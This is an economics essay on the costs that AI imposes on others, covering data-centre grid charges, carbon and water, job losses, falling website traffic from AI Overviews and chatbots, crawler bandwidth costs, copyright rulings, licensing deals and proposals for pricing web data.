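The wires, substations and transformers that customers share are harder to price than electricity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 100 terawatt-hours, so the grid charge is $10 per megawatt-hour. If data centres add 10 terawatt-hours and the grid has room for them, the charge falls to $9.09. But if the utility must spend another $200 million a year on new lines, the charge rises to $10.91 for everyone. Existing customers gain only if the upgrade costs less than $100 million a year, which is what the data centres would pay at the old rate.

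This helps explain why studies of retail prices can look more reassuring than PJM's auctions. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the American states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. Growth spread the cost of existing grids over more sales. The finding is a correlation between states, and part of it may arise because cheap power attracts large customers. It also covers years when many grids had spare capacity, so it is weak evidence about prices once that capacity runs out.

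By contrast, a data centre that pays only a small share of the cost of its grid connection has little reason to choose a site that needs fewer new lines. In 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion of data centres' connection costs on to customers in general, for 2024 projects alone.

Some states now charge large customers more directly. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Connection requests there then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so charging for requested capacity improved the demand forecast as well as protecting other customers.

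State rules alone can't settle who pays in a market that covers 13 states. Joint Consumer Advocates object to plans that would charge a utility with no data centres for capacity that data centres elsewhere need. According to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026), federal regulators approved only part of PJM's plan for the special purchase because of concerns about who would pay. In the version described in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026), PJM would pass the remaining costs to utilities, and each state would decide how much its data centres paid.

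### Carbon and water

A data centre could pay for every power plant and power line it needs and still not pay for the damage from its carbon emissions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, which produced about 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that each tonne does $190 of harm, or nearly $12 billion in total. The Trump administration has since stopped using that figure. At an earlier government estimate of $51 a tonne, the damage would be about $3 billion. AI accounted for only part of this electricity, but data centres have grown a great deal since 2023.

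The gap is large compared with the price of power. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which does $76 of harm at the higher estimate of $190 a tonne, while the average energy price in PJM in 2025 was $50.73 per megawatt-hour. Some PJM states make power plants buy permits for their emissions, but these cost far less than $190 a tonne. Coal generation in PJM rose by 19 per cent in 2025, while demand rose by 3.7 per cent. Higher gas prices may explain much of the shift to coal, but a high carbon price would have discouraged it.

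Several large AI companies voluntarily buy clean power. These purchases reduce emissions only if they lead someone to build a plant that would not otherwise exist. A data centre that contracts with an existing nuclear plant may leave other customers using more power from gas and coal.

Water usually has a price, but it is often too low. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly for cooling, which is less than half of what the country's public water systems withdraw in a day. The power plants that supplied the data centres' electricity consumed about twelve times as much. Even if direct use has tripled since then, it is still a small share of national use, but it can matter a great deal in a dry town.

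A water bill typically covers pumps, pipes and treatment, but not the user cost of taking the water now. Suppose a town charges $1 per cubic metre, but its next source of water is a desalination plant that costs $2.50 per cubic metre. A data centre that uses a million cubic metres a year pays $1 million and causes $2.5 million of costs, so other customers pay the remaining $1.5 million. Cheap water also encourages companies to use evaporative cooling rather than equipment that uses less water but more electricity.

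Groundwater can be worse because it may have no price at all. Under a traditional rule in Texas, landowners may generally pump water from beneath their land even if a neighbour's well runs dry, although local districts can impose limits. Much as in an open-access fishery, users can deplete a shared supply without paying for the loss to others.

### Jobs

Wages respond to AI much as electricity prices respond to data centres. If software makes translation cheaper, translators earn less and their customers pay less. But a worker can't always move to another job at the same pay, and the employer who automates doesn't bear the worker's lost income.

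Suppose a company pays a worker $50,000 a year and can save $10,000 of that by replacing her with software. If she finds another job at $45,000, she loses $5,000, and the two together are still better off. If the best job she can find pays $35,000, she loses $15,000, which is more than the company saves. The company's decision is the same in both cases. It may also stop hiring beginners, so fewer people learn the work and pass on what they know.

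American employers face a small charge for layoffs, since those that lay off more people usually pay more unemployment insurance tax afterwards. However, states cap the tax, and unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's wages and normally end within six months. Workers or the public pay for most retraining.

Measurable job losses from AI are still modest. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations and leaves out jobs they never advertised. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but a laid-off graphic designer, for example, is unlikely to become an electrician.

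Call centres provide more direct evidence of lost income. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the industry is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. The decline is also uneven. The Philippine industry association reports that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

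### When layoffs reduce everyone's sales

Workers who lose income also buy less, which could hurt companies other than the one that laid them off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect, in which several identical companies each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the resulting fall in spending is spread across the industry.

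A hypothetical task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. With ten companies in the industry, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises by $1 with each additional per cent of tasks automated. A company will automate until that cost reaches $66.50 ($70 − $3.50), which happens at 66.5 per cent of tasks. If the ten companies decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent, and all of them would make more profit. A voluntary agreement to do this would fail because each company would gain by breaking it. Hemenway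 Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the sales other companies lose when a company automates a task, here $31.50 per task. In their model, a basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much a company automates.

The size of the problem depends on what happens to the money companies save. In the basic model, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Economists usually answer that income has to go to someone, who will spend or invest it, and that a central bank can cut interest rates if demand is weak. Finviz reports this reply, though it was made to a different prediction of an AI-driven collapse in demand. An opinion article in GeekWire objects that a few very rich owners can't replace the spending of millions of workers. Their savings could still pay for new factories or data centres, but only if companies expect enough customers to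 justify the investment.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem persists when they let wages adjust or owners spend some of their profits in the industry. However, part of the loss they measure may be another pecuniary externality rather than a loss to society. The basic model keeps output constant, so weaker demand lowers prices. Its welfare measure includes the profits and wages that people lose, but not the benefit to customers of paying less for the same goods.

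The model's result also reverses if displaced workers end up earning more than before. Automation then increases other companies' sales, and each company automates too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely at present, because studies of earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of income. The call-centre workers who took lower-paid jobs fit that pattern, but they come from only one occupation. If most other displaced workers recover their pay quickly, the right tax could be much smaller than the example suggests.

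## How AI answers and crawlers affect the websites they draw on

AI companies pay for the electricity they use, though not for all of the damage from producing it. But they pay nothing for most of the web pages they use. Search engines never paid for pages either, but they sent visitors in return. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, call this a social contract, under which most sites have let search engines use their pages for 30 years in exchange for links.

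### Copying in exchange for visits

A search engine has to copy a page before it can help anyone find it. Website owners allowed this because of referrals, which are visits through a link on another service. A commercial site could show each visitor advertisements or try to sell a subscription. Wikipedia, which has no advertising, could ask for a donation, and some of its readers became volunteer editors. Nobody signed a contract, but a site that blocked a search engine lost visitors, and a search engine without the best sites had less to offer.

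Services that displayed headlines and short extracts seem to have helped the sites they copied from. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites research on Spain, where visits to news sites fell when Google News was unavailable.

An AI-written answer can make it unnecessary to visit the websites it draws on. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results. They draw on web pages and link to some of them, but many readers stop at the summary. Chatbots send fewer people to websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions on American desktop computers led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people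 also use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails, which wouldn't have led to a website visit anyway.

Suppose a page costs $300 a year to keep up to date and earns $10 for every thousand visits. At 40,000 visits a year it earns $400, so the owner keeps it. If AI answers cut its visits by 38 per cent, to 24,800, it earns $248 and the owner drops it. A fall of 20 per cent would have cost the owner $80 but left the page online, because it breaks even at 30,000 visits. The amount of content that disappears therefore depends on how many pages were already close to breaking even.

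Part of the owner's loss is ordinary competition. Pigou's gas works also lost customers to electric light, and someone who gets an answer in two seconds instead of two minutes benefits. But electric light worked just as well after the gas works closed, whereas an AI answer depends on someone having found and published the facts. If 40,000 people a year each value this page's information at 2 cents, it is worth $800 a year to them, whether they read it on the site or in a summary. Dropping the page saves $300 a year, but once the AI company's copy is out of date, those readers lose the $800 a year of value.

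### Why one AI company has little to gain from restraint

An AI company also loses a source when a page disappears, so it has some reason to keep the page going. In the example, an extra $52 a year would be enough. Suppose the page is worth $100 a year to all AI companies together. A single company that served every user would gain by paying the $52. If four companies share the users equally, the page is worth only $25 a year to each, so none will pay the $52 alone. If one did, the other three could still use the page for free.

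Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, builds this problem into a model much like the one for a fishery. Sites spend their income on new material, while old material goes out of date. AI companies choose how much of each page's value to keep instead of passing it back as visits. If they hold that share steady, the amount of useful material on the open web settles at:

N = K(1 − d/n)

K is the most material the web can support, given limits such as readers' attention. d is the share of its value that existing material loses each year. n is the yearly rate at which sites' income would renew the material if the amount were far below K. When n is no higher than d, the amount of material shrinks towards zero.

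This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose the material on websites loses 10 per cent of its value a year, and sites that keep all their visits can renew it at 30 per cent a year. The renewal rate falls in proportion to the share of visits that AI companies keep. The table shows the outcome when the companies divide users equally and each does what is best for itself in the long run.

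| Number of AI companies | Share of page value they keep | Material on the open web, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 56% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 14% |

If the companies kept 67 per cent, sites could no longer replace outdated material. Companies that plan for the long run get closer to that limit as their number grows, but don't cross it. Peyronnet finds that if companies care only about the quality of today's answers and there are enough competitors, each keeps everything and the open web's material disappears.

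The full model also lets site owners respond. The best sites close themselves to crawlers first, because they can earn the most from subscribers, so the average quality of the remaining sites falls. Other owners switch to material that goes out of date quickly, such as live data. Peyronnet assumes that users always prefer a direct answer to a visit, which favours the AI companies. Even so, users in the model do better in the long run if the companies keep no more traffic than a single far-sighted company would.

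The real market is less evenly divided than the one in the table. Google handles about 90 per cent of searches worldwide, so it would bear more of the loss from a declining web than one of four equal companies would. Nobody has estimated n or d for the real web, so we can't use the model to work out how close the limit is.

### Lost income and lost information

*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) studies an AI platform that decides how much referral traffic to leave to the sites its answers draw on. If the platform gives too little weight to the content those sites will need to produce in future, it leaves them too few visits. Information that is expensive to produce can then become "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics for a chain reaction that dies out because each step sets off too little of the next.

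Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every $100 a publisher spends on articles attracts enough visits to pay for $110 of new ones, so the publisher can grow. If AI answers divert a fifth of the visits, the same $100 brings in only $88. Spending that $88 brings in $77, and after six rounds less than half of the original budget is left.

In Chan's model, this decline can happen even when the sites are truthful, the AI answers are accurate and the users are rational. So customers can push a supplier to stop inventing facts, as lawyers have done with legal research tools, but that pressure would not prevent the decline.

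Visits also help search engines learn which sources are good. A search engine can observe whether people open a page and whether they return straight to the search results. With half as many visits, it needs about twice as long to learn which of two pages readers prefer. Chan argues that losing this information makes conventional search worse, so people rely more on AI and visits fall further.

Chan's proposals would therefore replace both the lost income and the lost information. "Visitor-replacement royalties" would pay sites for the visits that AI answers displaced. The page in the earlier example lost 15,200 visits, so a royalty of $152 would restore its income to $400. Audits of where answers come from and of information produced by people would make up for the lost signals. Chan would also compensate sites for "keystone" topics, presumably those on which much other information depends.

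A royalty of this kind requires an estimate of how many visits websites lose to AI answers. An AI company could make one by hiding its answers from a random sample of users and counting the extra clicks to websites. Because the company would have a financial reason to report a low number, an outsider would need to check the estimate. Researchers have already run a similar test on Google without its help.

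### What AI Overviews did to clicks

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of people in this group and in the comparison group either noticed no change or were unsure.

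When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times on average, not counting sponsored links. Those who had it hidden by the extension clicked 0.61 times, so the Overview reduced clicks by 38 per cent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests the Overviews caused the difference. People who saw Overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the reduction to 39.8 per cent.

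Google says the clicks that remain are of higher quality. According to the trade site PPC Land, the revised paper found no sign of this. People spent about as long on the pages they opened, and returned to the results about as often, whether or not they had seen an Overview. The two groups were also equally satisfied with Google, but this is weak evidence that Overviews are useless to readers, because a general question about satisfaction could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

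The experiment detected no change in clicks on sponsored links, which earn Google money. These clicks were so rare that it could have missed a small effect, but Google does not seem to bear much of the cost so far. The sites are more exposed to losing advertising revenue. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found display advertising on at least 50.6 per cent of the pages that Overviews cited.

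An earlier study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), used records of 900 American adults' ordinary browsing in March 2025, without changing what they saw. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. When an Overview appeared, they clicked on a source cited in it in only 1 per cent of visits.

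Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that the Overviews caused the difference, because people might have clicked less on the searches that trigger an Overview anyway. The difference remained after they controlled for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search. They also had to reconstruct the results pages in April, so some people may have seen something different in March. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. The later experiment avoids the most serious of these problems because it randomly assigned who saw the Overviews.

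Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect on one large site, Wikipedia. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. The affected group was English Wikipedia, which gets about 40 per cent of its traffic from the United States. The comparison groups were the German and French versions of the same articles, because Google had not yet made Overviews a standard part of search in Germany and France.

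The English articles in the German comparison received an average of 4,222 search visits a month from December 2023 to April 2024 and 3,559 from May to December 2024, a fall of 15.7 per cent. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8 per cent over the same period. If the English articles would otherwise have declined in the same proportion, AI Overviews reduced their search visits by 5.45 per cent. The comparison with French gives 4.82 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated the reduction at about 15 per cent, and both Peyronnet and Xu and colleagues still cite that figure.

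The result relies on the assumption that English and German readers' habits did not drift apart for some other reason. It would no longer be statistically significant if such a drift were larger than about 40 per cent of the biggest shift between the two languages before May. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a much larger loss, 16.5 per cent, but Japanese Wikipedia's readers differ more from English Wikipedia's readers than German Wikipedia's do. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

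Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. Referrals leave out the time readers save, so they can't show whether AI Overviews are good for society overall. But referrals bring a site advertising income, donors and new volunteers, so they are a sensible measure of whether it can keep going.

### Why the estimates differ

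The 38 per cent fall in clicks in the experiment applies only to searches that triggered an Overview, which were about 42 per cent of the total. Across all searches, clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or about 19 per cent. If the page in the earlier example depended on an average mix of Google searches, it would earn $325 a year and survive. A page that mostly answers direct questions would be at greater risk. Xu and colleagues tested trending searches in spring 2026 and found an Overview for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent of the others.

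The Wikipedia study's average includes even more people who saw no Overview, among them most readers outside the United States and anyone who used another search engine. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose Overviews cut clicks by 38 per cent wherever they appear, 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's search visits come from the United States and 90 per cent of those come through Google. Wikipedia would then lose about 2.5 per cent of its search visits if about 18 per cent of searches produced an Overview, as in Chapekis and colleagues' data, and about 5.7 per cent if 42 per cent did, as in the experiment. The measured loss of about 5 per cent falls within that range.

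The studies may therefore agree much better than their headline figures suggest. The calculation is approximate, because Google introduced Overviews in other countries during 2024 and Wikipedia's readers may not behave like other sites' readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suspect the experiment attracted unusually active internet users.

Individual sites can do much better or worse than the average. A study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Reddit communities received more comments after Overviews began to draw on them. Overviews link to Reddit unusually often. Xu and colleagues give the example of The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after losing 90 per cent of its traffic. Such cases are poor evidence about the typical site, because people report the worst ones and Google also changes its rankings for other reasons.

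Chatbots affect a different set of sites. Padilla and Lam found that people who took up chatbots visited education websites less, with no significant change in their visits to Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues found that advertising-funded sites received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites received a larger share. They also found that people used conventional search engines less after adopting ChatGPT. A study of clicks per Google search would not detect visits lost because people search less.

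AI could still increase some sites' total traffic. *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?* (Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues) describes a model in which summaries make each reader less likely to click but put a site in front of more readers. If a summary halves the chance of a click, more than twice as many people must see the site's link for its traffic to grow. That could happen for a little-known site that rarely appeared in ordinary results, but not for every site unless people ask many more questions.

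### The cost of being copied

Sites also pay to send their pages to AI companies' crawlers. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that crawlers caused 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Its bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) add in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that Wikimedia had difficulty serving human readers during traffic surges.

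Crawlers cost websites more per page than human readers do. Most people read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these on servers close to its readers. Crawlers go through everything, including obscure pages that have to come from a central data centre.

Smaller organisations have reported similar trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts instructions for open-source software, said that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000. When it blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store research papers, over 90 per cent of the 66 respondents had encountered aggressive crawlers. In a GLAM-E Lab survey that year, 39 of 43 libraries, museums and similar institutions had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of the 39 blamed crawlers collecting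 AI training data. Institutions with a crawler problem were probably more likely to respond to either survey, so the true shares may be lower.

Much of this copying is wasteful. If 20 companies each copy a 10,000-page site every week, the site sends out 10.4 million pages a year, even if only a few of its pages change. One shared copy would serve all 20 companies at a small fraction of the cost. But each company pays only to receive the pages, not to send them, so it would save little by sharing.

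A crawler's downloads appear on the site's bill, unlike lost visits. The owner can often trace them, unless the crawler disguises itself as an ordinary reader. Crawling is therefore easier to price than the loss of readers, and some sites now block crawlers or try to charge them. Noroozian and colleagues point out that blocking can also shut out researchers and web archives, which collect pages for the public's benefit.

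### Whether sites are publishing less

Researchers have measured the loss of visits much better than its effect on what sites produce. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe how lost traffic could weaken the incentive to write and maintain articles, but did not estimate whether it has. The experiment ran for two weeks per person, which was too short for publishers to respond.

Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman studied news sites from October 2022 to June 2025 and found that traffic declined only after August 2024, PPC Land reports. They found no evidence that AI was yet replacing editorial jobs. This early evidence counts against an immediate collapse, but publishers had less than a year to adjust their plans to lower traffic before the study period ended, and Overviews have become more common since.

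To estimate how much content is lost when visits fall, researchers would need to know how many pages are close to breaking even. A 19 per cent fall in traffic could close most pages if most earn only a tenth more than they cost, but if most earn twice what they cost, it would reduce profits and close very few. Published traffic figures don't include each page's costs, so researchers can't use them to tell which case applies. A useful test would be to compare how often sites add and update pages on subjects where Overviews are common with how often they do so on other subjects.

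AI also makes pages cheaper to write, which complicates any such count. If AI reduced the yearly cost of the example page from $300 to $200, the owner would keep it even if it earned only $248. But AI saves much less on a page that requires interviewing witnesses or testing ten vacuum cleaners. The number of pages could therefore rise while the amount of original reporting in them fell. Researchers would need a more direct measure of original work, such as how many reporters attend local council meetings.

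## Whether lawsuits, licences and crawler fees give web data an owner and a price

A website owner can charge an AI company for copying only if the owner can refuse. Before generative AI, few owners needed to know whether they could refuse, because the search engines that copied their pages sent them visitors in return. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, call online content a contestable input, a resource that a new technology makes valuable before anyone has settled who owns it. Low-altitude airspace is another, now that companies want to fly delivery drones through it. They expect courts and regulators to settle the rights, and political conflict over who gets them because so much money is at stake.

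AI developers did not wait for that answer. Beraja and Yuchtman suggest that developers copied first and counted on courts to approve later. Some developers now have a similar complaint. OpenAI, for example, objected when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have trained a model on ChatGPT's answers.

Copying a web page leaves it intact, so a property right that courts establish years from now could still help pay for new articles, whereas property rights came too late for the wild bison.

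### What the courts have decided

The largest payment so far came from a case about piracy. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, so Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion for the 482,000 books in the case. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees.

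Another judge gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected objections that the payout was too small (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026). Authors and publishers had by then filed claims for about 91 per cent of the books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

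The $3,000 is not a price for training, because under Alsup's ruling a company may buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it for the price of that copy. The same reasoning suggests a price of zero for a web page that anyone can read for free. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in good time. Without registration, an owner can't claim those large fixed damages, and hardly anyone registers a blog post or a forum answer.

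Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although Meta had also trained on pirated books. He stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence. They might have won with proof that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training found against the AI company. Ross Intelligence wanted to sell a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "an ordinary copyright case" in which a company copied a rival's material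 for a very similar purpose.

Ross's software only found passages in existing court opinions, so the ruling does not decide cases in which a model writes new text. Interested groups already disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the question as of 5 November.

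Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, and counting lost licence fees as harm makes that test circular. If AI companies normally pay for training data, a company that takes it for free deprives the owner of a fee, but the owner was entitled to that fee only if the copying was not fair use. The trial judge in the Ross case counted harm to the market for training data, as Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to.

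European law gives owners a clearer right to refuse. Companies may copy web pages for data mining unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply.

European courts have reached different conclusions about whether a trained model can itself infringe copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image model which stores no copies of its training pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty Images, the picture agency that brought the London case, had already dropped its claim about the training because it could not show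 that the training took place in Britain, and national rules are weaker if a developer can train its model elsewhere.

### What licences pay, and to whom

Some owners have sold licences without waiting for a ruling. The table gives the reported terms of several deals.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported payment | Who wrote the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Paid journalists |
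| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Paid journalists |
| Reddit | Google and others | $203 million in contracts lasting two to three years | Unpaid users |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | Authors, who receive half |
| Wikimedia | Google and others | About $3.4 million in the year to June 2024 | Unpaid volunteers |

An AI company buys a licence partly to avoid a lawsuit. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that a court would make it pay a publisher $100 million, it would pay up to $30 million, plus what it saves in legal costs, to remove the risk. An owner who can't afford to sue poses no such risk and has much less to sell. Bargaining can also cost a small site more than its data is worth. If the page in the earlier example is worth $100 a year to all AI companies together, nobody will pay a lawyer to negotiate over it.

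Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone copy its text, so Wikimedia's paid service sells fast, reliable delivery. Wikimedia can't charge much more for this than a company would spend on crawling the site itself. The service's $3.4 million was less than 2 per cent of the foundation's revenue. Wikimedia has since named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers, so the income has probably grown.

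Most of these payments also give publishers little reason to produce new articles. A publisher paid a fixed sum for its archive gets the same amount this year however many reporters it hires or dismisses. The contract encourages new work only if the publisher expects the buyer to offer more when it ends.

### Asking crawlers to stop, and charging them

Since 1994 website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. TollBit, a company that helps sites charge for crawling, found that about 13 per cent of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites did so in the second quarter of 2025. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a later TollBit report that put the share at 30 per cent of scrapes.

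TollBit profits when owners worry about this, and its customers are not typical of the web. Some AI companies also argue that robots.txt shouldn't apply when their software fetches a page because a user asked about it. Even so, nearly a third is too many for an owner to rely on the file. It also has little force in American law. In December 2025 a federal judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and held that ignoring it was not the same as breaking through a technical barrier. Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that several newer signals, including one designed for European data-mining reservations, have hardly been adopted.

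Blocking crawlers works better than asking their operators to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and a code that means "payment required". If the crawler accepts the price, it requests the page again and receives it, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site's owner. The system depends on recognising crawlers, and Cloudflare has accused the search company Perplexity of disguising its own, which Perplexity disputes.

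The example page in the last section needed another $52 a year to stay online. If 20 AI companies copy it every week, they make 1,040 copies a year, and a fee of 5 cents a copy would cover the $52. But the fee also gives them a reason to copy less often. If each company copied the page once a month, the owner would have to charge about 22 cents a copy. Less copying saves sites money, but it doesn't bring back lost readers, because a company can use one 5-cent copy to answer 10,000 questions.

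Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other companies launched in September 2025, lets site owners add machine-readable terms to robots.txt. These can include a fee each time an AI answer uses a page, so the total charge would rise with the number of readers the site loses to AI answers. However, only the AI company can count those answers. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard by December 2025, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay under it when it launched.

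### Leaving AI Overviews without leaving search

Google is in a stronger position than other AI companies, because few sites can block it without losing search traffic they need. Google lets sites refuse to have their pages used for training its Gemini models, but for a long time that setting did not cover AI Overviews. A site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to give up the text extracts below its ordinary search links or leave the search results altogether.

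The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' material without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search.

A right to refuse may still be worth little to one publisher. Suppose ten sites explain how to remove a wine stain, and one withdraws from AI Overviews. Google can write the same summary from the other nine. The site that withdrew still loses readers to the summary and no longer has a link in it. Copyright would not help either, since it protects an article's wording and not its facts.

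### Why owning the data may not be enough

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model this problem mathematically. Several creators each produce information about the same question, and a single AI company combines it into an answer. Each improvement in a creator's work costs more than the last. If the company may use everything for free, creators earn nothing and produce nothing.

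Giving each creator a strong property right helps, but the AI company still buys too little quality. The company sets the price, and to get better work it has to raise that price for all the work it buys. For example, if paying $10 per unit of quality gets it 10 units and paying $11 gets it 11, its total bill rises from $100 to $121. The eleventh unit costs the company $21, although the creator needed only $11 to produce it. If each unit is worth $20 to the company, it stops at 10. The best outcome would be 20 units, because a twenty-first would cost the creator more than $20 to produce.

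Quality is exactly half the ideal level in the model, even though everyone can bargain for free. Farboodi and colleagues blame the AI company's power over prices and also the overlap between creators' work, because each creator who sells gives away part of what the others know. Their proof, however, gives one half even when the work does not overlap at all, so the buyer's power alone explains the halving. Overlap lowers the price further, according to this formula:

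price = v / (2(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

N is the number of creators, and v is what a unit of quality would be worth to the company if no two creators' work overlapped. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in their work. It is 0 when the errors are independent and approaches 1 when all the creators make the same ones. The table applies the formula to ten creators, with v set to $20.

| Correlation | Price under free use | Price the AI company sets | Price that would produce the ideal quality |
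|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.1 | $0 | $5.26 | $10.53 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $1.82 | $3.64 |

The ideal price also falls, because a tenth account of the same event is worth less than the first. The market failure is the gap between the last two columns, so a low price for overlapping work is not always a failure.

A second version of the model adds a bias that creators share to different degrees. The most original creators, who hardly share it, again produce half the ideal quality, while the most conventional produce about 79 per cent or more. Farboodi and colleagues call this an originality penalty. The company pays original creators no less per unit, but they fall further short because their ideal quality is much higher.

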